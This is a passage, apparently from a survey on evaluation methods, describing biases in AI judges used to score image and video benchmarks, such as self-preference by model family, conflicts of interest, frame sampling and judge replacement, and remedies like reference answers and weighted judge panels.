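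In tests on text, whether a judge favors its own model family depends on the family. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. The effects were often small, but some were as large as the gap between two leading models. *CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark of child-safety risks, found no strong pattern of this kind, and its comparisons between models gave similar results with different judges.

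These results may not carry over to generated images, but stage-wise benchmarks have similar conflicts of interest. In ViGoR-Bench, Gemini 2.5 Pro is both the judge and one of the external planners, and the top-ranked image model, Nano Banana Pro, also comes from Google. Han and colleagues also used Nano Banana Pro to generate the starting images for the physical reasoning tasks, so on those tasks it edits its own images. Rescoring with a judge from another company could test for bias in the scoring, but it wouldn't remove any advantage the model gets from the starting images.

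In GGBench, the judge (GPT-4o) and the top-ranked model (GPT-5) both come from OpenAI, but the human ratings suggest that bias toward OpenAI models doesn't explain GPT-5's lead. GPT-5 is 11 points ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the experts' ratings and only three ahead in GPT-4o's. The experts also rated GPT-4 and GPT-4o slightly higher than the judge's scores would predict. This check is less informative about the planning score, which a preference for familiar wording would be more likely to affect.

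### Fluent text and sparse frames

Fluent writing can hide a false claim about an image. In one example from Wang, Guan and colleagues, VisualPRM rewarded a well-written step that relied on a cylindrical hole missing from the figure. Koyama and colleagues cite earlier findings that language models overrate text to which they assign high probability, which could also explain some of their preference for their own writing. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) therefore records the probability the judge assigns to each response and tests whether it explains preferences within a model family. In a stage-wise benchmark, a polished plan could raise the planning score, and possibly the process score too if the judge reads the plan alongside the images. It is unclear how large this effect is on generated images.

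Frame sampling can also favour certain models. In *WorldReasonBench*, the judge that compared pairs of videos received eight frames from each, whatever its length, so the frames from Sora 2's longer clips were further apart and showed more events. This judge ranked the two versions of Sora 2 first and second, while people ranked them fifth and sixth. In VIPER, judge noise may explain part of the drop in scores when the judge checks more frames.

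### Replacing the judge

When a developer withdraws or updates a judge model, new scores may no longer be comparable with old ones. *WorldReasonBench* found that judges differed in how often they agreed with people on the same pairs of videos. With ties excluded, the agreement rate was 63.0% for Gemini 3.1 Flash, 71.4% for GPT-5.4 and 74.4% for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. Judges from all three model families still ranked the proprietary video models above the open ones.

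A change of judge may therefore erase small gaps between models but leave large ones in place. GPT-5's three-point lead over Claude Sonnet 4.5 on GGBench could shrink or grow with a new judge even if neither model changed. Benchmark designers can account for this by keeping the original responses and rescoring them with the new judge. If rescoring them all is too expensive, scoring a sample with both judges would at least show how much the scores shift.

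### Remedies and their measured effects

Reference answers produced the clearest gain for generated images, as in ViGoR-Bench. Another approach is to check what a step assumes about the image before scoring its logic. In the method from Wang, Guan and colleagues, the solver lists the visual facts behind each step, and a separate model extracts facts from the image. If the two lists conflict, the method moves the scores of image-dependent steps towards neutral.

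This raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on VisualProcessBench from 67.1 to 68.6 and Qwen3-VL-235B's from 58.5 to 65.5. GPT-4o-mini gained less than a point. Much of the gain probably came from the extracted facts, which the judges also received as evidence, because moving a score towards neutral doesn't by itself turn a positive verdict into a negative one.

AI judges can be more reliable when they answer specific questions than when they give an overall impression. In *WorldReasonBench*, ranking video models by a judge's answers to prepared questions gave a correlation of 0.955 with the human ranking, compared with 0.804 when a judge compared whole videos. The judge answering questions also saw four frames per second instead of eight frames per video, which may explain part of the difference.

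Panels of judges can reduce bias towards particular models. Koyama and colleagues found this when they combined several models, weighted to match human ratings, and accuracy did not fall. The weights can matter, since a weighted average of the judges in *CAREBench* agreed with people better than a plain average did. A panel is less useful against errors that its members share, because averaging their scores won't reveal a misplaced intersection that every judge missed.
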